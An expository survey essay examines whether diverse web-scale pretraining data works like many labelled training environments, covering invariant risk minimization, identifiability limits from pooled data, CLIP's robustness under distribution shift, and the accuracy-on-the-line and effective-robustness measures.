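# Whether diverse web-scale pretraining data works like many training environments

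## Training environments, spurious features and the claim about web data

An image classifier trained in the ordinary way on labelled examples can rely on any cue that predicts the label, including cues that a person would not use. Some of these cues stop predicting the label outside the training data. One line of research tries to solve this by comparing data from many separate sources to identify the unreliable cues. Such data is expensive, and few collections have their sources marked. A cheaper approach is to train on a large part of the web, which mixes a great many sources, and to expect that the classifier will not rely on unreliable cues as a result.

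The standard illustration of the problem comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Suppose somebody trains a neural network to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most of the cows are in green pasture and most of the camels are in desert. The network fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it reached a low training error by simply classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

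An *environment* is a source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as one hospital, one camera or one website. The shape of the animal is an *invariant feature* because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. The landscape is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label changes across environments. A *distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and its test data, as with the beach pictures. A *domain* is a narrower kind of environment, a group of images that share a style, such as photographs or sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* and note that the causality literature treats generalising to an unseen domain as learning from multiple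 environments.

### Why one environment is not enough

In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another do. To simplify the arithmetic, we can also assume that cows and camels are equally common and that camels stand on grass in 20% of their pictures in the first country and 10% in the second. A picture with grass then shows a cow 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second, while a cow's shape indicates a cow in both. Someone with pictures from only the first country couldn't tell whether the 80% figure would change elsewhere, because it could reflect a fact about cows or a habit of the local farmers.

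Merging the two collections in equal parts does not help, because grass then appears with a cow 85% of the time, just as it would if the figure were 85% in both countries. *Pooled training* (technically, empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary training that minimises the average error on all the merged data. Those data show only the 85% figure, and using the grass lowers the error whenever the animal is small, blurred or half out of the frame. *ZIN* (2022) makes the general point that two processes with different invariant features can produce exactly the same merged data.

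The handwritten digits in MNIST, a popular dataset, came from different writers under different conditions. Its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the shuffling destroyed the information about which patterns are stable across writers.

A small regression from the same paper shows how strongly pooled training can favour the wrong variable. Let *Y* be the quantity to predict, *X*₁ a cause of it and *X*₂ an effect of it:

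*X*₁ = noise with variance σ²
*Y* = *X*₁ + noise with variance σ²
*X*₂ = *Y* + noise with variance 1

The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Regressing *Y* on *X*₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both, so that relation is invariant. Regressing on both variables gives *X*₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), about 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other, and leaves less than a tenth for the cause, *X*₁. A pooled fit therefore relies almost entirely on *X*₂. In a new environment where something sets *X*₂ to a million regardless of *Y*, the pooled fit's error is enormous, while the rule *Y* = *X*₁ works as before. The only sign in the training environments that *X*₂ is unreliable is the small change in its weight from 0.91 to 0.95.

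*Invariance learning* uses the environment labels to look for that kind of shift. It seeks a predictor that is optimal in every environment, and it measures success by the worst error across all environments, including unseen ones, rather than the average error on the training data. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version, training searches for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best in every environment. A representation that keeps the grass fails this test because the best weight on grass differs between the two countries.

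Comparing two environments exposes only the cues that differ between them. If both countries' photographers used the same camera in the same season, the comparison reveals nothing about camera or season. Photographs contain many incidental cues, so researchers want many environments, and theorems specify how many are required. Even labelled environments don't guarantee good generalisation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple setting in which invariant risk minimization prefers an invariant predictor that generalises worse to new environments.

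### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Much of the evidence on web data comes from CLIP, a model (and the method that trains it) which learns to match images with their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built the original at OpenAI from 400 million image–text pairs that they had collected from public sources on the internet. They looked for pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words from English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query in order to cover as many visual concepts as possible. Training adjusts two networks together, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a vector. For a batch of *N* pairs it computes the similarity *s*ᵢⱼ (a scaled cosine) between every image *i* and every caption *j*. Of the *N* × *N* possible pairings, *N* are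 real and the other *N*² − *N* are wrong. The *contrastive loss* rewards high similarity for the real pairs and low similarity for the wrong ones:

*L* = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ log( exp *s*ᵢᵢ / Σⱼ exp *s*ᵢⱼ ) + log( exp *s*ᵢᵢ / Σⱼ exp *s*ⱼᵢ ) ]

The first logarithm scores the choice of the right caption for each image, and the second scores the choice of the right image for each caption. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each image has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The formula doesn't refer to sources or environments. Using any property of an image that helps to pick out its caption lowers the loss, including grass if captions with the word "cow" tend to accompany pictures of it.

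*Zero-shot classification* uses this matching to classify images without training on the task. The user writes a short text for each class, typically "A photo of a cow" and "A photo of a camel", and the text network converts each into a vector. The image network does the same for the picture, and the prediction is the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. In 2021 the best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs. That matched the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples, none of which CLIP had used. The results on shifted data attracted more attention. Across seven test sets of naturally occurring shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions and household objects in odd positions, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between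 accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted images.

### The claim

On a hopeful reading of such results, a web-scale corpus comes from a very large number of sources, each in effect an unlabelled environment. Correlations differ between sources. A farming site shows cows on pasture, a veterinary manual shows them in stalls, a toy shop shows plastic ones on a white background, and a travel blog may show one on the beach. A rule based on grass lowers the error on some sources and raises it on others, whereas a rule based on the animal's shape works on all of them. A model trained on all the sources together should therefore keep the correlations that hold across all of them and lose the rest, without environment labels or a special algorithm.

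Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, come close to a theoretical version of this claim. They cite the internet corpora behind large language models as an example of data from multiple sources, and they prove for a simplified problem (recovering a matrix from linear measurements) that standard gradient descent can reach the invariant solution without any added penalty. The proof requires that each training batch come from a single environment, that the steps be sufficiently large, and that the environments vary enough. When batches mix environments, as in ordinary shuffled training, gradient descent in their model converges to the invariant part plus the average of the spurious parts. In this setting, pooled training therefore finds the invariant solution only if that average is close to zero, which means that the spurious correlations in different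 parts of the web have to cancel. This seems doubtful for cows and grass, because even if some sources show cows elsewhere, cows presumably stand on grass more often than camels do over the web as a whole.

Several groups have credited CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its data, with different degrees of confidence. Radford and colleagues suggested two possible causes, the large and diverse pretraining set and the use of natural language, and did not choose between them. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, concluded from controlled experiments that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause. In 2025 Kempf and colleagues wrote that recent work had converged on this view. The claim above, however, is about how diverse data produces robustness, which this agreement does not settle.

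### Two explanations and their predictions

Diverse data might make models robust because variation across sources makes them drop spurious features (the *invariance explanation*), or because it already contains data like the test data (the *coverage explanation*). On the coverage explanation, a model recognises a cow on a beach because it has trained on cows on beaches, and a sketch of a cow because it has trained on sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly the same two possibilities, in which CLIP might have learned more robust representations from the diversity of its natural images, or might simply have seen many images from the domains that were supposed to be new to it.

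The CLIP paper is an early source of the coverage explanation. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP scored only 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, less than logistic regression on raw pixels, a very simple method. They searched the pretraining data and found almost no images that resembled MNIST digits. In their view, CLIP did little to address the underlying brittleness of deep learning. It was instead a way around the problem, based on their hope that with such a large and varied dataset "all data will be effectively in-distribution". They called that assumption naive.

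They also checked for copies of test images in the training data. The median overlap across 35 datasets was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the results don't come from memorised test images, though they note that they could not check how many copies their detector missed. But it doesn't rule out the coverage explanation, because a training set with no copies of the test sketches can still contain millions of other sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use the term *domain contamination* for cases where the training data includes images in the same style as a test set that was meant to be new. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), which proposes a way to fine-tune CLIP, takes up their point that such contamination could explain the generalisation that others had assumed.

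Removing a whole domain from the training data can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose researchers remove every sketch from the corpus but keep the photographs, paintings and clip art. If the model learns features that identify a cow across those styles, it should recognise sketched cows nearly as well as a model that trained on sketches. If robustness instead comes from having seen each style in training, accuracy on sketches should drop sharply and recover as sketches are added back.

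In practice, the test is less clean. Clip art looks somewhat like a sketch, so some success on the missing domain is also consistent with coverage. And removing *all* the non-photographic images removes the variation in style as well as the test domain. We would then expect a drop under the invariance explanation too, because nothing in the remaining data shows that texture and colour are dispensable. Such a drop is evidence against the idea that varied photographs are enough, but weaker evidence about what varied styles can do. Kempf and colleagues used a more informative design, which leaves out one style, keeps the others, and compares the resulting model both with one trained almost only on photographs and with one that has seen the missing style.

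Both explanations predict failure when a misleading cue is common to most of the web, but for different reasons. If nearly every source shows cows on grass, grass looks like an invariant feature, and a learner that keeps whatever holds across sources will keep it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that the diversity of environments matters more than their number, and that when the spurious feature does not vary across environments, the invariant part can be unidentifiable even with unlimited data. Ten thousand websites that share a spurious correlation therefore amount to one environment. The coverage explanation predicts errors on combinations the corpus lacks, and fewer errors where it contains enough exceptions. Radford and colleagues warn in a footnote that a zero-shot model cannot have learned correlations specific to a benchmark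 it never trained on, but can still exploit those the benchmark shares with the pretraining data.

A failure on a cue that varies little across the web shows that web data has not removed the model's reliance on that cue, but it does little to decide between invariance and coverage. Cues that vary widely are more informative. Invariance predicts that the model ignores them even in combinations it was never trained on, while coverage predicts that accuracy follows how often each combination occurred in the training data. But it is hard to find out which cues vary. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, points out that annotating spurious features throughout web-scale pretraining data is impractical.

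The same question arises for systems that learn goals. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system learns a proxy that matched the intended goal in training, then pursues the proxy where the two differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes how training that covers only some of the possible environments can create such proxies. If diverse pretraining made models discard proxies in general, it might offer some protection in unforeseen situations, whereas if it only covered more situations, it would protect only in those similar to the training data.

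## Theory: what can be learned from pooled data without environment labels

Much of the theory on learning with environment labels concerns the conditions under which invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, works. The method splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. With *R*ₑ for the average error in environment *e*, the task is to

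minimise Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,
subject to: given Φ, no other classifier has a lower *R*ₑ than *w* in any training environment *e*.

The first line alone is pooled training, with equal weight on each environment. The second line rules out representations that keep spurious features such as the grass. This constraint is hard to enforce directly because it contains a separate optimisation problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix *w* at 1 and add a penalty to the error, λ · ‖∇*R*ₑ‖², with the gradient taken with respect to *w*. A gradient of zero means that no small rescaling of the model's output would lower the error in that environment, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

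Invariant risk minimization was tested on coloured digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A model trained on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Invariant risk minimization reached 66.9% in the test environment, not far below the 73.0% of a model trained only on grey digits.

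### How many environments the method needs

Two environments were enough for the coloured digits, but colour was the only spurious feature there. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if there are more than *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* training environments and they differ enough. Here *d* is the number of input dimensions and *r* is the number of independent features that the representation keeps. With 100 dimensions and 10 features kept, it takes more than 100 environments to meet this condition. They call the result pessimistic, since two often sufficed in their experiments.

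Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold for a simple model in which all features are Gaussian given the label and the input is a linear mixture of them. The best solution to the constrained problem uses only invariant features if the number of training environments, *E*, is greater than the number of spurious features, *d*ₛ. Otherwise, it relies on spurious features.

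The reason is that spurious features can combine into something that looks invariant. Let μₑ be the vector of their averages for the positive label in environment *e*, and σₑ² their variance. A weighted sum of the spurious features with weights *p* has the same best classifier in every environment if

*p* · μₑ = *c* σₑ² for every *e*, with the same constant *c*.

This is a set of *E* linear equations in *d*ₛ unknowns, so it has a solution whenever *E* ≤ *d*ₛ and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent. The combined feature satisfies the invariance constraint and also carries information about the label, so adding it lowers the training error. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with few environments and many spurious features, a predictor built only from spurious features can satisfy the constraint and beat the invariant predictor in training. The threshold is consistent with the coloured-digits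 example, which has two environments and one spurious feature, although that task is not linear. Photographs have far more incidental cues than there are labelled environments.

The result is worse for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the invariant one on inputs near any of the training environments and matches the pooled one everywhere else. On the training data, the constructed and invariant predictors differ on a fraction of inputs that shrinks exponentially as *d*ₛ grows, so the penalty is nearly the same for both. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, the constructed predictor behaves like the pooled one on nearly every input, and its accuracy is close to zero if the correlations there are strongly reversed. They prove that such a predictor exists and scores well on the penalised objective, but not that gradient descent would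 find it.

Rosenfeld and colleagues add that training environments that approximately cover the whole space of environments would guarantee generalisation, but that pooled training should then do just as well. This is encouraging for web data if the web covers that space, but the model would then succeed because its training data resemble the test data, which is the coverage explanation.

The large number of environments is partly due to the algorithm. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) extends the linear model by letting the covariances of the spurious features vary randomly between environments. Its algorithm splits the environments into small groups. It finds the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances, given the label, match across the first group, and discards the rest. It then repeats this on the remaining combinations with a new group.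 Each round removes only spurious dimensions, and a spurious combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. If each round halved the number of spurious dimensions, removing a thousand would take about ten rounds, so the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of *d*ₛ.

In the same model, Chen and colleagues prove that pooled training and invariant risk minimization can still fail when *E* ≤ *d*ₛ. In their hard cases, any linear classifier whose accuracy even slightly exceeds a certain modest level in all training environments does no better than chance once the spurious averages flip sign. They also mention an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but call it extremely brittle because it depends on the details of the model.

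All of these theorems assume unlimited data from each environment, so the number of environments is the limiting factor. More importantly, the successful methods all use environment labels and an objective built around them. Web pretraining has neither, so a corpus does not satisfy the theorems' conditions even if it has more than *d*ₛ, or more than log *d*ₛ, sources.

The fact that web pretraining can do without class labels doesn't help either. Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, adapted invariant risk minimization to unlabelled data, but their methods still need a label for the environment each example came from. The linear version subtracts one environment's covariance matrix from the other's and keeps the directions in which the difference is zero. In their three-dimensional example, the invariant component points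 along (1, 1, 1) with variance 1, and the environmental component points along (1, 1, −1) with variance 10 in one environment and 2 in the other. Merging the data leaves only an average of the two covariances, so the difference is lost. Ordinary principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, would then give a direction close to the environmental one, (1, 1, −1).

### Two processes with the same pooled data

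*ZIN* (2022) shows that no algorithm can always recover the invariant features from merged data. Its counterexample uses two equally large environments and three binary variables, which we can think of as a digit's shape, colour and label.

In the first process, shape is invariant. It agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the second process, colour is invariant and agrees 85% of the time in both, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Averaged over the environments, shape agrees 75% of the time and colour 85% in either process. Since the two agree or disagree independently of each other given the label, the pooled probabilities are simple products:

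| Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Pooled probability, in both processes |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 |
| yes | no | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 |
| no | yes | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 |
| no | no | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 |

Someone with only the pooled data therefore can't tell which process produced them. More data would only help estimate the same four numbers more precisely, and a larger network would still have only those numbers to learn from. With the environment labels, invariant risk minimization identifies the right feature in each case.

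Theorem 1 in *ZIN* generalises the example. Any pooled distribution of inputs and labels from several environments could also have come from another process with different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process. Any method that uses only input–label pairs must therefore rely on a further assumption, and it will fail where that assumption is false.

The experiments in *ZIN* show this on two datasets. One follows the first process, and the other, MCOLOR, follows the second. In each dataset's test environment, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Two of the methods are designed to work without environment labels. EIIL infers environments from the behaviour of an ordinary first model, then applies invariance learning to them. LfF ("learning from failures") gives more weight to examples that a biased first model gets wrong.

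| Method | Environment labels | Shape invariant: training / test accuracy (%) | Colour invariant: training / test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training on the invariant feature only | no | 75.2 / 72.1 | 85.0 / 85.0 |
| Pooled training | no | 86.4 / 14.5 | 86.3 / 80.1 |
| Invariant risk minimization | yes | 71.4 / 66.4 | 84.9 / 84.7 |
| EIIL | no | 72.5 / 67.2 | 74.0 / 17.8 |
| LfF | no | 76.7 / 21.2 | 76.6 / 74.2 |

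EIIL does as well as invariant risk minimization on the first dataset but fails on the second. It only works if its initial model relies on the spurious feature. In the second dataset colour is the invariant feature, but the initial model still relies on it because it is the stronger cue, so EIIL discards the feature it should have kept. Pooled training mostly follows colour in both datasets, so it does badly on the first and well on the second. Its training accuracy is almost identical on the two, as we would expect, because their pooled distributions are identical.

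The theorem is consistent with web pretraining succeeding, but it implies that when pooled training finds the invariant feature, this is because that feature was also the better predictor on average. Whether a cow's own features predict the label better than grass does in web data is an empirical question.

### What pooled training does with counterexamples

*ZIN* does not address how much the mix of sources would have to change before pooled training followed shape in the first process. The figures in the rest of this example come from simple arithmetic on *ZIN*'s numbers and are not published results.

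Where shape and colour disagree, the lowest error comes from following the cue that is right more often. Colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%, so the ideal pooled model always follows colour. In a new source where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, it scores 10%. (The trained networks scored 14.5% and 17.1%, which is close.)

Now let a share *s* of the training data come from sources of that reversed kind, with the rest as before. Colour's average agreement becomes

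0.85(1 − *s*) + 0.10*s* = 0.85 − 0.75*s*.

Colour's average reliability falls to 75%, the reliability of shape, at *s* = 0.10/0.75, or about 13%. Beyond that point the model follows shape. Colour carries no information when its average reliability reaches 50%, at *s* = 0.35/0.75, or about 47%. If the reversed sources make up more than 80% of the data, colour is again the stronger cue, but in the opposite direction.

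| Share of reversed sources | Colour's average agreement | Cue the model follows | Accuracy in a reversed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | colour | 10% |
| 10% | 77.5% | colour | 10% |
| 20% | 70% | shape | 75% |
| 47% | 50% | shape | 75% |
| 90% | 17.5% | colour, reversed | 90% |

The jump from 10% to 75% looks like what the invariance explanation describes. A model that follows shape also scores 75% in a source where colour agrees with the label half the time, or never, even if no training source was like that. Pooled training can therefore produce a predictor that ignores a spurious cue, but it does so because the pool contains enough counterexamples, not because the sources vary. Ten thousand sources with agreement rates spread evenly between 80% and 90% still average 85%, so the model still follows colour. Two sources are enough if one is reversed and supplies a fifth of the data.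 Invariant risk minimization, by contrast, can use the difference between 80% and 90% even when no source is reversed.

The direction of the counterexamples matters as well as their share. If colour in the added sources is random rather than reversed, so that it agrees with the label half of the time, the average agreement is 0.85 − 0.35*s*. The switch to shape then comes at about 29% instead of 13%, and the average stays above 50% unless such sources make up the entire corpus. A source in which the cue is missing has even less effect. A toy shop's photographs of plastic cows and camels on white backgrounds may help a network learn their shapes, but they give no evidence about which animal grass indicates. Most of the web's diversity is presumably of these weaker kinds, since few websites show mainly camels on pasture and cows in deserts.

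We also shouldn't expect a switch as sharp as the one at 13% in real images. At *s* = 20%, colour still agrees with the label 70% of the time. If some digits are so smudged that their shape is right only 60% of the time, the best pooled model will follow colour for those digits. Similarly, a model could identify clearly visible cows in photographs by shape but rely on the grass for small or half-hidden ones. The model stops relying on colour entirely only when colour agrees with the label 50% of the time on average, which requires an almost exact balance between normal and reversed sources.

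Small sources have little influence. A model with an average error of 1% can be wrong on every picture from sources that together supply 1% of the data. A bias that all sources share survives in full, because no source lowers its average. Xu and colleagues' result on gradient descent is similar, since with mixed batches the spurious parts disappear only if they average out to zero.

### When the invariant feature is perfectly reliable

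The coloured-digits experiment is arguably rigged against pooled training, because the experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels. If shape were right 95% of the time, the pooled model would follow it without any counterexamples. Arjovsky and colleagues concede much of this in the dialogue that closes their paper. They say that when some predictor in the model class makes no errors in any environment, training to zero error is a sensible way to look for it, though this would take data from many environments. They also suggest that pooled training works so well on ordinary image benchmarks because people label the pictures by looking at them, which often makes the relation between picture and label stable.

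I think this is the best theoretical case for web pretraining, and *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) makes it precise.

They assume that causal features determine the label, spurious features only correlate with it, and a given picture has the same label probabilities in every domain. They prove that a model that is optimal in every training domain is also optimal in every other domain, provided that the training domains together contain every combination of causal and spurious features. The proof requires no environment labels. A flexible enough model with unlimited pooled data would be optimal in every training domain, because the best prediction for each picture is the same everywhere.

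The condition on combinations is very demanding. Thirty yes-or-no cues have more than a billion combinations, while the original CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs. Vuong and colleagues note that nobody can verify such conditions from a limited number of domains. When the condition holds, the model generalises because it has already seen every combination in the test, so the condition is close to a formal statement of the coverage explanation.

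This result differs from the coloured digits in whether the spurious feature carries information about the label that the invariant feature lacks. In Vuong and colleagues' setup it does not, so a model trained on enough data gains nothing by using it. In the coloured digits, colour gives information about which labels the experimenters flipped, so using it lowers the error even for a model that reads shapes perfectly. Web captions probably fall in between. A caption's author often looks at the picture, but may also know things it does not show, or mention the farm and not the cow. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy. The X-ray does not determine the label, and the relation between them may change across environments.

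### Captions, web addresses and dates as partial environment labels

Pictures on the web come with captions, URLs and often dates, which might stand in for environment labels. *ZIN* proposes a method for using such side information, written *Z*. The method learns to sort the examples into a few groups using only *Z*, choosing the groups across which the current predictor looks least invariant, while training the predictor to be invariant across them.

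Two conditions determine whether this works. Let *H*(*Y* | *X*) be the lowest expected loss with which anyone could predict *Y* from *X*.

1. *Z* must add nothing to the invariant features. For every grouping ρ(*Z*), *H*(*Y* | invariant features, ρ(*Z*)) = *H*(*Y* | invariant features).
2. *Z* must expose every spurious feature. For each one there must be a grouping that lowers *H*(*Y* | that feature) by at least some fixed amount.

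Under some further assumptions, *ZIN* proves that the two conditions are sufficient. It also proves that the method discards invariant features if the first condition fails and keeps spurious ones if the second fails. The side information must not be a direct cause or direct effect of the label, or be detailed enough to identify the label or the individual example. The proofs cover feature selection and linear representations, but not deep networks in general.

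Captions do badly on the first condition. In CLIP's training, the caption is the prediction target and usually includes the class name, so grouping by caption amounts to grouping by label. Other words in the caption, such as "beach" or "barn", are more promising, but they also violate the condition if the background gives any information about the animal that its visible shape does not.

A full web address is unique to each picture, so it identifies the example and fails the first condition. The name of the website is coarser, but it fails the first condition too, because a dairy farm's site shows far more cows than camels, which helps to classify a blurred animal. Upload dates probably carry little information about the animal, but the link between cows and grass probably doesn't change much from year to year, in which case dates fail the second condition. Information that separates the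 sources well tends to be informative about the label too. A bias common to the whole web fails the second condition whatever the side information is.

Imperfect side information can still be useful. *ZIN* reports an experiment on classifying land cover from satellite data, with training outside Africa and testing in Africa. Pooled training reached 58.3%. The ZIN method reached 66.1% with location as side information and 62.5% with climate, which partly predicts land cover and so violates the first condition. Giving the climate data to the pooled model as an extra input lowered its accuracy in Africa to 54.8%. EIIL, which uses no side information, reached 64.8%, so the advantage over guessing the environments was small on this task. In another experiment, on recognising smiles when smiling correlates with gender, the worst test accuracy rose from 47.6% with one annotated attribute as side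 information to 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimization with the gender labels reached 75.0%.

Even ideal side information would not help ordinary caption training, which forms no groups and penalises no differences between them. The contrastive loss may even encourage the model to learn features specific to a source. For example, a website might watermark its pictures and write its captions in a recognisable style. In a batch that mixes many websites, the watermark helps match pictures to captions, so the loss rewards the model for detecting the source. If every pair in the batch came from that website, the watermark would not help. Xu and colleagues similarly require each batch to come from a single environment. A model that can detect the source might also adjust its predictions to it, as language models may do from context, but that is different from dropping the spurious feature.

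### Recent work on latent environments

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to do without environment labels, mostly by adding assumptions of the kind that *ZIN* showed to be necessary. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) describe the problem as circular, because people need environments to identify spurious correlations but need to know which correlations are spurious to define good environments. Their method creates environments by transforming the training data, such as by rotating images or changing the strength of a colour correlation, and learns how often to apply each transformation. It doesn't require source labels, but the user still has to choose a family of transformations that includes the relevant ones.

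The guarantee also weakens quickly as the new mix of environments moves away from the learned one. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss on the new mix exceeds the average training loss by at most a term for limited data plus √(ρ/2), where ρ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new mix from the learned one. If the test consists entirely of one environment that had a share *q* in training, then ρ = ln(1/*q*). The extra term is 0.59 for *q* = 1/2 and 1.07 for *q* = 1/10. The second value is larger than the largest possible loss, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. For an environment that was absent from training, ρ is infinite. Here too, the guarantee depends on the share of similar data in the training mix.

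Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, study a setting closer to web pretraining, in which a model trains on pooled medical scans with no record of which environment each came from. They give the model the raw image, whose relation to the label changes between environments, and a set of features whose relation to the label is assumed to be stable. They argue that pooled training will rely on the raw image and neglect the stable features, because the raw image is highly predictive within the training data. They therefore hide parts of the input at random during training, so that the model must sometimes predict from the stable features alone. Under their assumptions, this prevents training from settling on a solution that ignores those features.

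The impossibility result does not apply here because the model's designers already know which input is stable. The stable features come from a separate network, pretrained on synthetic scans, whose stability Diaz and colleagues checked empirically. Their theory explains how to use stable features once they exist, but not whether pretraining on pooled web data would produce them.

They also prove that if the unstable features carry extra information about the label in every environment, a predictor that uses only the stable features has a higher loss in each environment than the best predictor that uses both. In their experiments, training on the stable features alone did no better than training on raw images with extensive augmentation. For a model trained to minimise its average loss over the web, the same result means that dropping an informative spurious feature raises that loss, with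 no offsetting reduction unless the corpus contains enough counterexamples.

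## Comparisons across trained models: accuracy on the line and effective robustness

It is hard to check whether the web contains enough counterexamples to a misleading cue, but researchers can test the models trained on it. The simplest test is to take many trained models and compare each one's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on data from elsewhere.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models. For each pair of datasets, they trained many kinds of model, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, on the first dataset. They then measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the first dataset (the original test set) and on data from the second (the shifted test set). They plotted each model as a point, with original accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on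 the vertical.

Both axes use a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy *a* with Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so the scale stretches the region near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. On this scale, for many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line, a finding known as *accuracy on the line*. The table gives R², the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

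| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of its test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images, 2002–2013) | images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects (rendered objects) | the same objects with altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
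| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife cameras), models pretrained on ImageNet | cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a CIFAR-10 model's size, regularisation or optimiser moved it along the line but not off it. Stopping its training early, or training it on a random subset of 1% to 80% of the images, had the same effect. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks, but at lower accuracy.

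Miller and colleagues also give a simple model in which such a line has to appear. The label is +1 or −1, and an input consists of *d* measurements that average μ for the positive label and −μ for the negative one, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ), so its accuracy on the probit scale is θ·μ/σ. The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the noise by γ. On the probit scale, the classifier's new accuracy is

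(α/γ) · (θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ).

The first term is the old accuracy multiplied by a constant. The second nearly vanishes when *d* is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of it. All classifiers therefore fall near a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, an accuracy of 97.7% drops to 91.9%, and an accuracy of 84.1% drops to 75.8%.

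### Effective robustness

The line provides a baseline for judging whether a model is unusually robust for its accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed such a measure. Let acc₁(*f*) and acc₂(*f*) be the accuracy of model *f* on the original and the shifted test set, and let β(*x*) be the shifted accuracy that the trend of baseline models predicts for an original accuracy of *x*. The *effective robustness* of *f* is

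ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)).

They fitted β as a straight line to 78 standard ImageNet models on the logit scale, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which has much the same effect as the probit scale. A model on the line has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is.

Fang and colleagues report that a typical model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet loses about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy loses only about 6. So β(75%) is about 63%, the CLIP model scores about 69%, and its effective robustness is about 69 − 63 = 6 points.

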